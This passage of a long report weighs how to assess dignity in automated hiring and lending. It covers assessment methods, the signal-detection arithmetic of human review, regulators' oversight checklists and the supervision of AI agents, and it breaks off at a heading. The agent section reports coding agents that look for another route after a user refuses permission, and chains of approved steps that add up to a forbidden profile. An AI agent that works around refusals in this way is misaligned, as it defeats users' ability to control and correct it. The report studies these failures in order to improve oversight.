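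Suppose the average scores for feeling like an object, on a seven-point scale, were as follows:

| | Short email | Reasons and an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Software | 4.5 | 3.2 |

In this invented result, the machine adds 0.1 or 0.2 points and the lack of a hearing adds 1.3 or 1.4. The retailer should then worry about the hearing and could keep its software. If the software's interview left people at 4.3 while the recruiter's brought them down to 3.0, defenders of human decisions would have evidence that being heard by a person differs from being heard by software. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, typical of Kim and McGill's results, researchers need about 175 people in each of the two groups they compare. They would need considerably more to show that the machine matters more in one column than in the other.

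Automation often changes the decision itself, and an experiment like this misses any resulting harm because it holds the decision constant. In Dong and colleagues' virtual factory, the clearest effect of the rule-based AI was that workers earned 11 cents less per round, and giving everyone equal pay would have hidden it. Robodebt did much of its damage by making doubtful debts easy to raise, which a comparison of identical letters from clerks and computers would not have revealed. The retailer would therefore need a second trial, in which recruiters and software each work as they normally would, to compare how many applicants each rejects and how many of those rejections are mistaken.

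## Attempts to turn dignity into criteria for assessing a system

Even if the retailer ran both trials, it would not know whether it may use the software. It might learn that rejected applicants who got no interview feel more like objects, and that recruiters make more mistakes than the software does. But neither the retailer nor a regulator could work out from these results how badly an organisation may treat applicants before it violates their dignity. To decide that, they need criteria, which are features of a system that anyone can check and that indicate a violation.

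In 2022 Orwat and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet worked out criteria for assessing AI systems against human dignity. Courts can manage without such criteria because judges usually rule after the event, on the case of a particular person whose circumstances are known. A company that assesses its software before using it needs a general rule because it has no particular person to consider. Without one, two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same software, and nobody could show which was wrong.

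### The choices behind a criterion

Whoever assesses a system has to choose what dignity requires, and a company that assesses itself has a motive to choose a conception under which it passes. Suppose the retailer tells every applicant about the software and offers a proper appeal, but still scores people by the records of former employees. Martini and Nink would probably be satisfied. Someone who follows Eidelson would ask whether the application form had room for an applicant's reasons for leaving her last job. The system would fail under Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, if that argument applies to hiring at all, however good the form was.

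Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers can measure the concentration at which a chemical makes workers ill, and regulators can set a limit below it. Orwat and colleagues argue that no such evidence can determine an acceptable level of infringement of a fundamental right. A study might show that the software wrongly rejects three good accountants in a hundred, but whether three is too many is a political question. The answer also varies with the setting. Missing an illness is usually worse than raising a false alarm, while convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one.

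Most systems affect several rights at once. Orwat and colleagues list eight problems with combining the risks into a single number, which assessors are tempted to do because they can compare it with a threshold and monitor it over time. For instance, the weights given to each risk are value judgements that look like measurements, and a percentage scale implies that a company may infringe a right up to a point. Another problem is that common privacy metrics measure how well a system keeps people anonymous or their data secret, but not whether people become reluctant to use their freedoms, which was the German court's worry in the census case.

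The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have left many of these choices to standards bodies and the companies that develop AI. Orwat and colleagues objected that standards bodies have no democratic mandate, and that a company would weigh an infringement against its own profits, whereas a court asks whether it serves the public interest. The final Act requires companies to keep the remaining risks "acceptable", but Orwat noted in 2024 that it leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

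The same article by Orwat comes closer to criteria by listing factors that may indicate a violation of dignity. They include severe discrimination, lack of individual examination, comprehensive profiles, consent from people who cannot know what they are agreeing to, and heavy dependence on the decision-maker. A regulator could turn these factors into questions fairly easily, but would still have to decide how many of them, and how much of each, amount to a violation.

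### What an assessor has to write

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain other uses such as credit scoring and life and health insurance (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*). A ministry that uses recruitment software to hire an accountant must therefore carry out the assessment, while an ordinary retailer using the same software is exempt. Article 27 belongs to the same part of the Act as the postponed duties in Article 26, so it should also start to apply to recruitment in December 2027.

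The ministry would have to describe how it will use the software, how often and for how long, whom the software is likely to affect, and what specific harm they risk. It would also have to describe its arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. None of these headings mentions dignity. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the Act identifies. An official could fill in every heading by writing only about discrimination and data protection.

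The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance on assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessment team studies the system and its setting, consults the people the system may affect, assesses the possible impacts and plans how to reduce them. Severity has three components: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how fully they can be restored to their earlier position). The team also estimates the probability of each impact. The guidance has no formula for combining these variables, so the authorities or the team choose the method.

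The first of HUDERIA's 17 areas of concern covers dignity together with physical and mental integrity. Its description mostly concerns police use of force, custody and threats to health, but the examples of risks include the potential of AI systems "to dehumanise and objectify individuals". An assessor at the retailer could write here that the software reduces applicants to a score, which a recruiter approves without reading their files. The scope would be four hundred people per vacancy, and the probability would be close to certain because this is how the system normally works. The retailer could partly reverse the harm by reopening an application.

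The scale is much harder to rate. An assessor who thinks an accurate rejection harms nobody will rate it low, while one who thinks everybody deserves a hearing will rate it high. The entry on dignity gives no criterion for choosing between these views, so the assessor has to supply one.

HUDERIA has other advantages. Consultation might reveal that applicants object more to being given no reasons than to the use of software. The Council of Europe also warns that oversight can be "illusory" when a system does most of the work under a person's nominal supervision, so an assessor should give little credit for the recruiter's click. A team can also reject a system at an early stage because it is incompatible with human rights. But at the same stage the team considers whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and a team that wants the software may pay more attention to that comparison.

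### A loan system that passes

Cosentini and colleagues offer a method with definite numbers, called FRIAct. An assessor first answers a questionnaire about the system's design, data, transparency and oversight, which gives an average risk from 1 to 10. For each right that the system might affect, the assessor then rates the intensity of the worst harm, the effort needed to put it right, and the likelihood of an error that causes it, again from 1 to 10. Before the system is in use, the calculation is:

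severity = (intensity + effort) / 2

impact = severity × likelihood

final score = 0.3 × questionnaire result (rescaled to 100) + 0.7 × impact

A system passes the assessment for a given right if it scores below 50. From 50 up to 75, its owner must reduce or monitor the risk before continuing, and at 75 or more the project cannot continue as planned. Cosentini and colleagues admit that the weights are arbitrary and call both the weights and the thresholds a starting point.

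They try the method on a fictitious bank whose software gives loan applicants a credit score. A chatbot presents the score to a loan officer, who makes the decision and can override the score by giving reasons. They rate the intensity of the harm to dignity at 10 out of 10, because a wrongful refusal could severely undermine someone's sense of agency and worth. But they rate the effort at 2 and the likelihood at 1, because they consider human oversight strong. This gives a severity of 6 and an impact of 6. With a questionnaire result of 31, the final score for dignity is 13.5, so the system passes easily even though the potential harm has the highest intensity rating.

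The pass is reasonable if loan officers catch nearly all the wrongful refusals. Cosentini and colleagues assume that they do, but the experience of lenders in the *SCHUFA* case suggests otherwise. If the officers approved every score and the software were so bad that a violation of dignity was "almost certain", the likelihood rating would be 9. With the other ratings unchanged, the impact would rise to 54 and the final score to 47.1, so the bank would still pass. A careful assessor would also raise the ratings for effort and oversight, which would probably take the score above 50. With the same questionnaire result, the score would reach 75 only if a violation of the greatest intensity were certain and nearly impossible to put right.

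The method also overlooks how applicants are treated when the system scores them accurately. MediaLaws' *Questions proposal* (2025), the guide that accompanies the method, tells assessors to ask whether a system risks treating individuals as "mere data points", ignoring their unique characteristics and needs. But the bank's dignity rating is about wrongful refusals, and the likelihood scale measures the chance of an error. If the software made no errors, it would get the lowest likelihood rating, however the bank treated its customers.

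Choosing which rights to assess is another value judgement. Cosentini and colleagues rated the bank's system on nine of the fifty rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They included the right to marry but left out data protection and non-discrimination, perhaps because other assessments cover those two.

The questionnaire deals better with serious faults. Some answers stop the assessment immediately, however good the other answers are, for example if nobody can override the software, if nobody can explain or verify its output, or if nobody could correct unfair behaviour. But the retailer would get past the question about overrides, because its software's decisions take effect only after a person approves them. That counts as a risk of just 3 or 4 out of 10, even if the approval takes only a few seconds.

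### Four criteria for one applicant

An assessor could apply the same kind of rule to dignity itself. The four criteria below come from the main objections to automated decisions and from Orwat's factors.

| Criterion | What an assessor could check | The rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual information | Does anyone consider relevant facts about her that are easy to obtain? | Not met: the form asks only for dates, and the recruiter reads only the score |
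| Reasons | Does she get the real reasons, in a form she can dispute? | Not met: she gets a polite email |
| A hearing | Can she respond before the decision is final, and could her response change it? | Not met |
| Limits on profiling | Does the retailer collect only what is relevant to the job? | Mostly met: it does not look into her private life, but it does use the time she sent the form |

Suppose the retailer adds a box for explanations to the form, sends every rejected applicant an honest account of her score, and stops using the time the form was submitted. An assessor now gives it 8 out of 10 for individual information, 9 for reasons and 10 for limits on profiling, but 0 for a hearing, because nothing an applicant says after applying can change the result. Its average is 6.75, higher than that of a competitor that scores 6 on every criterion, although the competitor's applicants get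 a hearing. If the assessor required at least 5 on each criterion, the competitor would pass and the retailer would fail.

The need for information about the individual conflicts with the limits on profiling. A hearing eases this conflict because the applicant can choose whether to mention her father's illness, and the retailer does not have to search for it.

Many human recruiters would also fail this test. Defenders of the criteria could accept that such recruiters violate applicants' dignity, but it seems more sensible to make the required minimum depend on what is at stake, so that a shop could automatically refuse someone a discount without holding a hearing. Orwat and colleagues similarly propose defining in advance where automated decisions are prohibited, which would cover cases where nobody can explain the criteria to the person affected and decisions about things that are essential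 for a decent life.

### Testing the models themselves

Impact assessments depend largely on what an organisation reports about itself, but researchers can also test language models directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 25 models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. The researchers chose six behaviours and wrote instructions that GPT-4.1 used to generate the test messages.

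| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% | 62 to 81% for four of the newest models, under 10% for 12 older ones |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a benefit such as money | 42% | Meta 56%, Anthropic 25% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph of facts | 40% | xAI 51% |
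| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% | Anthropic 60%, xAI 18% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% | Claude 3.5 models 89 to 94%, Claude 4 models 12 to 24% |

Each behaviour has 500 tests. Every reply starts with 10 points, and another model, o3, deducts points for specified faults. In the learning tests, for instance, a reply loses 7 points for giving the complete answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. A model's score is its average over the 500 tests.

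To check o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.58 between o3 and the average human score, but only 0.32 between each person and the average of the others. The researchers take this as support for using an AI judge. The results also suggest that people disagree a good deal about what supports agency, and a judge can apply rules consistently even if the rules are wrong. For example, the benchmark rewards a model for refusing to be a companion, which someone who wants an AI companion may find patronising.

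The results give no reason to expect more capable models to respect agency more. Claude's score on social boundaries fell sharply between two generations, which shows that a developer can lose a behaviour it once achieved. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, were from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a target.

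The benchmark captures only a small part of dignity. All six behaviours concern how an assistant treats the person using it, but the applicant does not use the retailer's software. If the retailer replaced that software with an AI interviewer, the tests of clarifying questions would become relevant, because a model that asks why she left her last job has at least begun to give her a hearing. But each test ends after one reply, so it cannot show whether her answer would make any difference. The benchmark does not cover profiling or the reasons for decisions about people. Its averages can also hide serious failures, since a model that treated 450 users perfectly and 50 as badly as possible would score 90 per cent.

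### Whether a score makes dignity tradable

A harms worksheet from Microsoft has rows for "dignity loss" and economic loss, which assessors rate for severity, scale, probability and frequency. In the filled-in version, the potential for dignity loss is moderate and the potential for economic loss is low. A manager with a limited budget would naturally compare the two rows, and might accept some loss of dignity if preventing it cost too much.

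Orwat and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. They argue that nobody should balance human dignity against other rights, and that respecting people's dignity partly means not evaluating them in numbers. The German court took a similar view in the hijacked aircraft case. On this view, giving dignity a score treats it as something that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

*Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) defends measurement, arguing that most of the EU's duties to assess digital risks are "meaningless" without clear criteria. Malgieri and Santos accept that a court must in the end rule that a right either was or was not violated, but argue that interference with a right comes in degrees. Staring at a person in a crowd interferes slightly with her private life. Filming her there is worse, filming her in her living room is worse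 still, and filming her in the toilet is close to the worst case. The EU's Court of Justice already requires judges to measure how serious an interference is when a state restricts privacy. Malgieri and Santos also criticise many assessment methods for defining severity with near-synonyms such as "intensity" or "gravity", a criticism that also applies to FRIAct.

Their best examples concern privacy, which a state may restrict for a good enough reason. The Charter declares dignity inviolable, so these examples do not show that anyone may balance dignity in the same way. But measuring a wrong does not mean permitting it. A court can award more compensation for worse degrading treatment without implying that milder degrading treatment is allowed. Trade-offs arise when a formula lets a good score on one criterion offset a bad score on another, as the average did when good explanations made up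 for the missing hearing. Setting a minimum score for each criterion prevents this, and an assessor has to measure each criterion to apply its minimum.

Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to measure dignity also has a drawback, warning that people tend to ignore risks that nobody has quantified. When an organisation's calculations, such as the Dutch tax office's business case for looking for fraud, leave out a harm, even officials who would agree that dignity matters more than money can easily forget that harm.

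A minimum also conceals a trade-off, as opponents of scoring could point out. If a regulator requires recruiters to spend five minutes on each file when half an hour would be better, it is probably to save on wages. No workable rule about hiring can avoid such a trade-off. But a legislature would make it in public and for every employer, which is roughly what Orwat and colleagues want. The retailer could then no longer decide for itself that a few seconds are enough, or make up for so short a review with a better privacy policy.

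## How oversight is designed and how its quality is measured

Requiring recruiters to spend five minutes on each file would give them time to notice mistakes, but it would not ensure that they noticed any or could act on them. Researchers have tried to specify what else a reviewer needs, and two European regulators have published ways to check whether a reviewer makes any difference.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

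In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and her colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs to achieve it. The first requirement is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. If a manager restored the software's decision every time a recruiter overrode it, the recruiter would have only a "pseudo-option".

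Epistemic access means understanding the situation well enough to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. The recruiter must be able to tell when a score might be wrong, but does not need to understand the model's mathematics.

A person has self-control if they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Approving files may well be that dull by the four-hundredth one.

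The overseer also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist reviewer could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm. Conflicting roles are probably a more common problem. Suppose the recruiter must both fill the vacancy with the best candidate and guard against unfair scores. If the only way to correct an unfair score is to interview someone who looks weaker on paper, the recruiter has a reason to leave it uncorrected.

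Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how they handle the risk. A recruiter who sees only a number for a few seconds lacks epistemic access. On this account, the recruiter is not to blame for missing a mistake, but whoever gave one recruiter four hundred files may be.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and a design choice that improves one can weaken another. If the recruiter has to write a report after every override, they may read the files more carefully, but they may also stop overriding scores when they can't put their doubts into words. Some researchers suggest hiding the score until the reviewer has formed an opinion, because people who see a high or low number first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. This probably makes the opinion more independent, but the recruiter then has to assess every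 applicant from scratch, which the retailer bought the software to avoid.

### Layers of oversight

The four conditions describe one person, but people other than the applicant's recruiter could also catch a mistake. Gaube and colleagues treat a task and its oversight as two layers, each with its own people, technology and organisational rules. One person may have a role in both.

Besides the real-time and systemic oversight that the recruiter and the analyst could provide, the framework includes compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual obligations. In each kind, overseers follow the same loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, intervening if necessary, and then monitoring what happens next.

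| Step | Recruiter (real-time) | Analyst (systemic) | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads the application alongside the score | Compares scores and rejection rates each month | Reads complaints and colleagues' reports |
| Assess | Could 31 be wrong or unfair for this applicant? | Has the software become less accurate, or harsher on older applicants? | Does the problem break the law or a contract? |
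| Decide | Whether to rely on the score | Whether the change is large enough to act on | Whether the retailer may go on using the software |
| Intervene | Ignores the score and assesses her independently | Warns recruiters and has the model retrained | Orders a correction or a halt |

Monitoring can fail because the information is unavailable, because the overseer does not notice it, or because the overseer misinterprets it. All three could affect the applicant. Her reason for leaving her last job is unavailable because the form has fields only for dates. The six points she lost for applying after midnight may be in a log that the recruiter never opens. If the screen did show that she lost nine points for a short job, the recruiter might take this as evidence that she is unreliable.

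To intervene, the overseer must be able and allowed to act, and the action must be feasible in the time available. The recruiter can overrule the software for one applicant, but would have to tell the analyst to stop it deducting points for late-night applications.

Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore gets a tool that warns of bad audio, and can ignore the score. Adding layers of oversight gives more people a chance to catch a mistake, but documenting this design revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

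### Monitoring as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe the overseer's job using signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study tasks such as spotting a faint light or a tumour on a scan. The signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. The overseer can be right by overriding a faulty output or approving a sound one, and wrong by approving a faulty output or overriding a sound one.

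Two rates describe the overseer's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides. A reviewer who overrides everything has a perfect hit rate and is useless, so researchers combine the two in a measure of how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

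The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Someone who overrides at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 5 per cent are wrong. A reviewer fixes 40 per cent of the wrong ones and overrides 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | Software wrong (500) | Software right (9,500) |
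|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 200 errors fixed | 475 new errors |
| Reviewer approves | 300 errors remain | 9,025 correct decisions |

The reviewer leaves 775 errors, while the software alone, or the recruiter who approves everything after a glance, would leave 500. The reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones far better than chance, with a d′ of about 1.39, but right outputs outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, and the reviewer introduces more errors than they fix.

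The general condition is easy to derive. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. For each decision, the reviewer removes p·H errors on average and adds (1 − p)·F. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

p·H > (1 − p)·F

With p at 0.05 and H at 0.40, F must stay below 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1 per cent. If the reviewer brought F down to 1 per cent and still caught 40 per cent of the wrong outputs, 395 errors would remain.

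Telling the reviewer to be more cautious would not achieve this, because a cautious reviewer also overrides fewer wrong outputs. In the usual version of the model, where both kinds of output vary equally around their averages, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.39 does best by overriding only about 62 of the 10,000 decisions. That fixes 39 errors and creates 23, a small net gain of 16 correct decisions from reading 10,000 files. To do much better, the reviewer needs more information or more skill.

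The condition also becomes stricter as software improves. If only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the same reviewer must keep F, the share of right outputs wrongly overridden, below 0.4 per cent to help. If 30 per cent were wrong, F could be as high as 17 per cent. Reliable software also makes automation bias more likely, since it is reasonable to pay less attention to something that rarely fails. Review therefore does most good when the software is bad, which is also when there is a strong case for not using the software at all.

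This arithmetic counts all errors equally. If the software wrongly rejects a good accountant, she loses a job, whereas if the recruiter wrongly overrides a rejection, the retailer may lose only an hour on an interview. The reviewer in the example does more good than harm if fixing an error does at least 2.4 times as much good as a new error does harm. Because the retailer bears the wasted interview but not the applicant's lost job, it may want the reviewer to be much more cautious about overriding rejections than the applicant would.

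A more basic problem is that a retailer trying to calculate H and F usually does not know which rejections were wrong, because it never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

### What the regulators suggest checking

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025 and followed it with *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. The 2025 report disputes the assumption that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. It advises organisations to treat a system as though it were operating alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The checklist is for self-assessment and does not test compliance with the law.

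The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on a similar tool, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025. It issued the final guidelines that summer, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Both regulators want organisations to produce evidence about their reviewers, but some may have none. The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, has told its government that AP was concerned that human intervention after the tax office's software selects people was not always meaningful, or that the office could not yet show that it was.

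Both regulators want reviewers to have real authority. The EDPS checklist covers whether job descriptions state that operators may override the system, and whether operators can halt it without fear of reprisal. A retailer could quickly put this in writing without making it true in practice. Poland's employment services gave advisers formal power to change how an algorithm classified job-seekers, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited them from using it. Asking when somebody last stopped the system, and what happened to them afterwards, would be more informative.

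Workload is easier to count. EDPS suggests limiting the number of cases per shift and giving reviewers no other duties during oversight. AP sets no ideal time per case, because that depends on the decision, but asks how many cases reviewers handle each day and whether they have a target. A recruiter can still rush through a limited number of cases to go home early. Average time per case can also mislead, because a recruiter who spends nine minutes on each promising applicant and one minute on each rejected applicant averages five minutes if the two groups are the same size.

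Extra time may not help much if reviewers use it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as focusing on borderline cases or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. These were small design workshops that did not measure which approach caught the most errors. A recruiter who focused on borderline applicants, with scores near 50, would not review an applicant who scored 31, even if that score was wrong.

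EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override, and AP suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output. But the override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. They may have been rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer of software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would agree with it just as often. The reviewer who raised the number of errors from 500 to 775 agreed with the software 93 per cent of the time.

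Recording overrides can also change how often people make them. According to AP, the Polish advisers learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. They seldom made any changes. A target for overrides would create the opposite problem, because a recruiter who was short of the target could easily approve a few more applicants just to meet it.

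Evaluators can plant errors to test oversight when they don't know which outputs are wrong. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, then show the screener whether they spotted them. EDPS recommends something similar for automated decisions, and AP calls it "mystery shopping". The retailer could add an application from an invented accountant whose score is low only because the software misread a date. The share of such cases that recruiters caught would estimate H.

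That estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if there are so many that recruiters start watching for them. The test also doesn't measure F unless the retailer plants some correct outputs. Without those, a recruiter who overrides everything suspicious would score very well. Somebody has to think of an error before planting it, so the test is least useful for errors that nobody at the retailer has imagined.

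Sampling can find unexpected mistakes because auditors look at real decisions. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent of the logs as an example and asks for both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. But the audit happens after the rejection emails have gone out, and it helps people outside the sample only if the retailer then corrects the software. Sampling can also miss errors that affect small groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are over sixty and the software wrongly rejects 20 of them. A 10 per cent sample would include about ten of the older applicants, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that it would include none of the 20 who were wrongly rejected. EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is less certain.

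Organisations can also combine these checks. AP suggests adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has selected, so that reviewers can't assume there is something wrong with everyone they review. EDPS suggests having two people judge important cases independently, and regularly testing reviewers without the software. If two recruiters who had not seen the applicant's score of 31 both wanted to interview the applicant, the retailer would have some reason to doubt the score, although both recruiters might share a prejudice that the software lacks.

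### Supervising agents

All these checks depend on the software producing one output, which a person then accepts or rejects. AI agents instead work towards a goal in many steps, such as searching the web, editing files and sending emails, and often ask the user for permission along the way.

Suppose the retailer replaces its scoring software with an agent that takes 50 steps to process each application, and one step in a thousand is wrong. About 5 per cent of applications will then contain a wrong step, which is close to the error rate in the earlier example. But if the recruiter has to approve every step, 400 applications will produce 20,000 requests, about 20 of them for wrong steps. With a hit rate of 40 per cent, the recruiter would catch about eight of these, and would create more errors than they fixed if they refused more than one in 2,500 of the correct steps. Wrongly refusing a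 step often causes only a delay, so the count exaggerates the harm, but nobody can read 20,000 requests carefully.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. This resembles the conflict of roles that Sterz and colleagues describe. Users who keep approving requests to let the work continue stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some users switch the requests off entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the user could not tell from the request what would happen. One request named a routine-looking setup script but not the commands inside it. These figures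 can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Even a clear request may not give the reviewer enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that this information may lie outside the action under review. The retailer's agent might ask to look up the applicant's public posts, then to save a note about her father's illness, and two days later to include "all notes" in her assessment. A recruiter might reasonably approve each one, but together the three requests would produce the kind of profile the retailer had decided not to build.

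Refusing permission may not work either, because agents are designed to look for another route when they are refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who had refused several requests, watched the agent try a different approach, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A refusal that blocks only one route comes close to a pseudo-option.

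The same study warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. This makes approval records even harder to interpret than override records for single decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic, an AI company, suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may have learned to ignore routine steps and watch for signs of trouble. We would need to know how many serious errors they missed to judge whether that is safer.

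Asking a human reviewer to check fewer actions could improve oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends the reviewer five actions with one that sends hundreds, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time the dangerous request arrives. Suppose the selective safeguard sends the reviewer 70 per cent of dangerous actions and lets the rest through unreviewed. If the reviewer, who is still fresh, catches 90 per cent of those sent, 63 per cent of dangerous actions are stopped. If the other safeguard sends every dangerous action but its tired reviewer catches only 30 per cent, 30 per cent are stopped. The selective safeguard loses its advantage if it is bad at recognising danger, because the dangerous actions it misses never reach a human.

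Commercial products have yet to solve this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the usual alternative to constant requests is a second AI system that reviews the agent's actions, and that users may have little or no control over this second system. Users can also set rules in advance, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that these may not suit later situations. *Let the Agent Do It?* sensibly proposes showing users how easily they could undo an action and requiring extra confirmation when they could not. The retailer's agent could then sort files freely but would have to stop for confirmation before sending a rejection.

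### The applicant in the error count

The applicant's score of 31 was accurate, so a table of hits and false alarms counts her among the 9,025 people whose correct results the recruiter approved. She would be counted there whether the recruiter glanced at her score or spent an hour discussing her application with her. Planted errors and override rates would not distinguish the two cases either.

A recruiter can even score worse on this count for listening to an applicant. If the recruiter phoned the applicant, learned why she had left her last job and decided to give her a chance, the retailer would have to record a false alarm, because she would have done the job worse than the people it hired.

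Both regulators mention the person concerned. The EDPS checklist includes an accessible way to appeal. AP says a reviewer may need to contact the person, for instance to find out why a form field is empty, though it warns that such questions can be unwelcome. But these conversations serve mainly to improve the decision. AP suggests tracking the number of complaints, objections and requests for human intervention, which will be low if applicants have never heard of the software.

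The retailer could keep a separate record of whether each applicant had a chance to respond before the decision, and what the recruiter did with any response. An auditor could compare a sample of these records with what applicants remember. Without that comparison, a recruiter with four hundred files could quickly tick "applicant heard" without having considered what the applicant said.

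## Whether human reviewers correct machines

A retailer seldom finds out which applicants its software wrongly rejected, so it can hardly tell whether its recruiters correct those errors. Researchers can test this in an experiment by deciding in advance which suggestions will be wrong or biased and observing how people respond to them.

### Advice that professionals mostly ignored

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a large experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. Each also got a loan of 100 points, which an imaginary project tripled, and chose how much to pay back.

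The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. Their "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Their "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from just over 91 per cent to 84.5 per cent.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. Roughly a third worked alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told those who saw an AI's grades which AI it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

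The advice had little effect on individual choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and afterwards rated it no less fair. Ignoring the advice also cost them money. Bankers without AI got back 109 points on average, about the same as choosing at random. Those with the generic AI got 110, but would have got 120 by always following it.

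The shifts were small, but they changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women, although 51 per cent had said beforehand that they preferred men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the generic AI, according to the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The longer report finds this reversal among the male professionals.

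The results for nationality were different. German professionals were biased against Italian applicants when they worked alone. The generic AI increased this discrimination, and the fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not reduce it.

The reviewers did not correct a bias that the researchers had warned them about, but the discriminatory advice was more profitable, which gave them a reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A recruiter whom the retailer rewards for good hires is in a similar position. The reviewers also had only the facts that the AI had and could not question applicants, so the experiment left out the main advantage that a human reviewer might bring.

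### Advice that people copied

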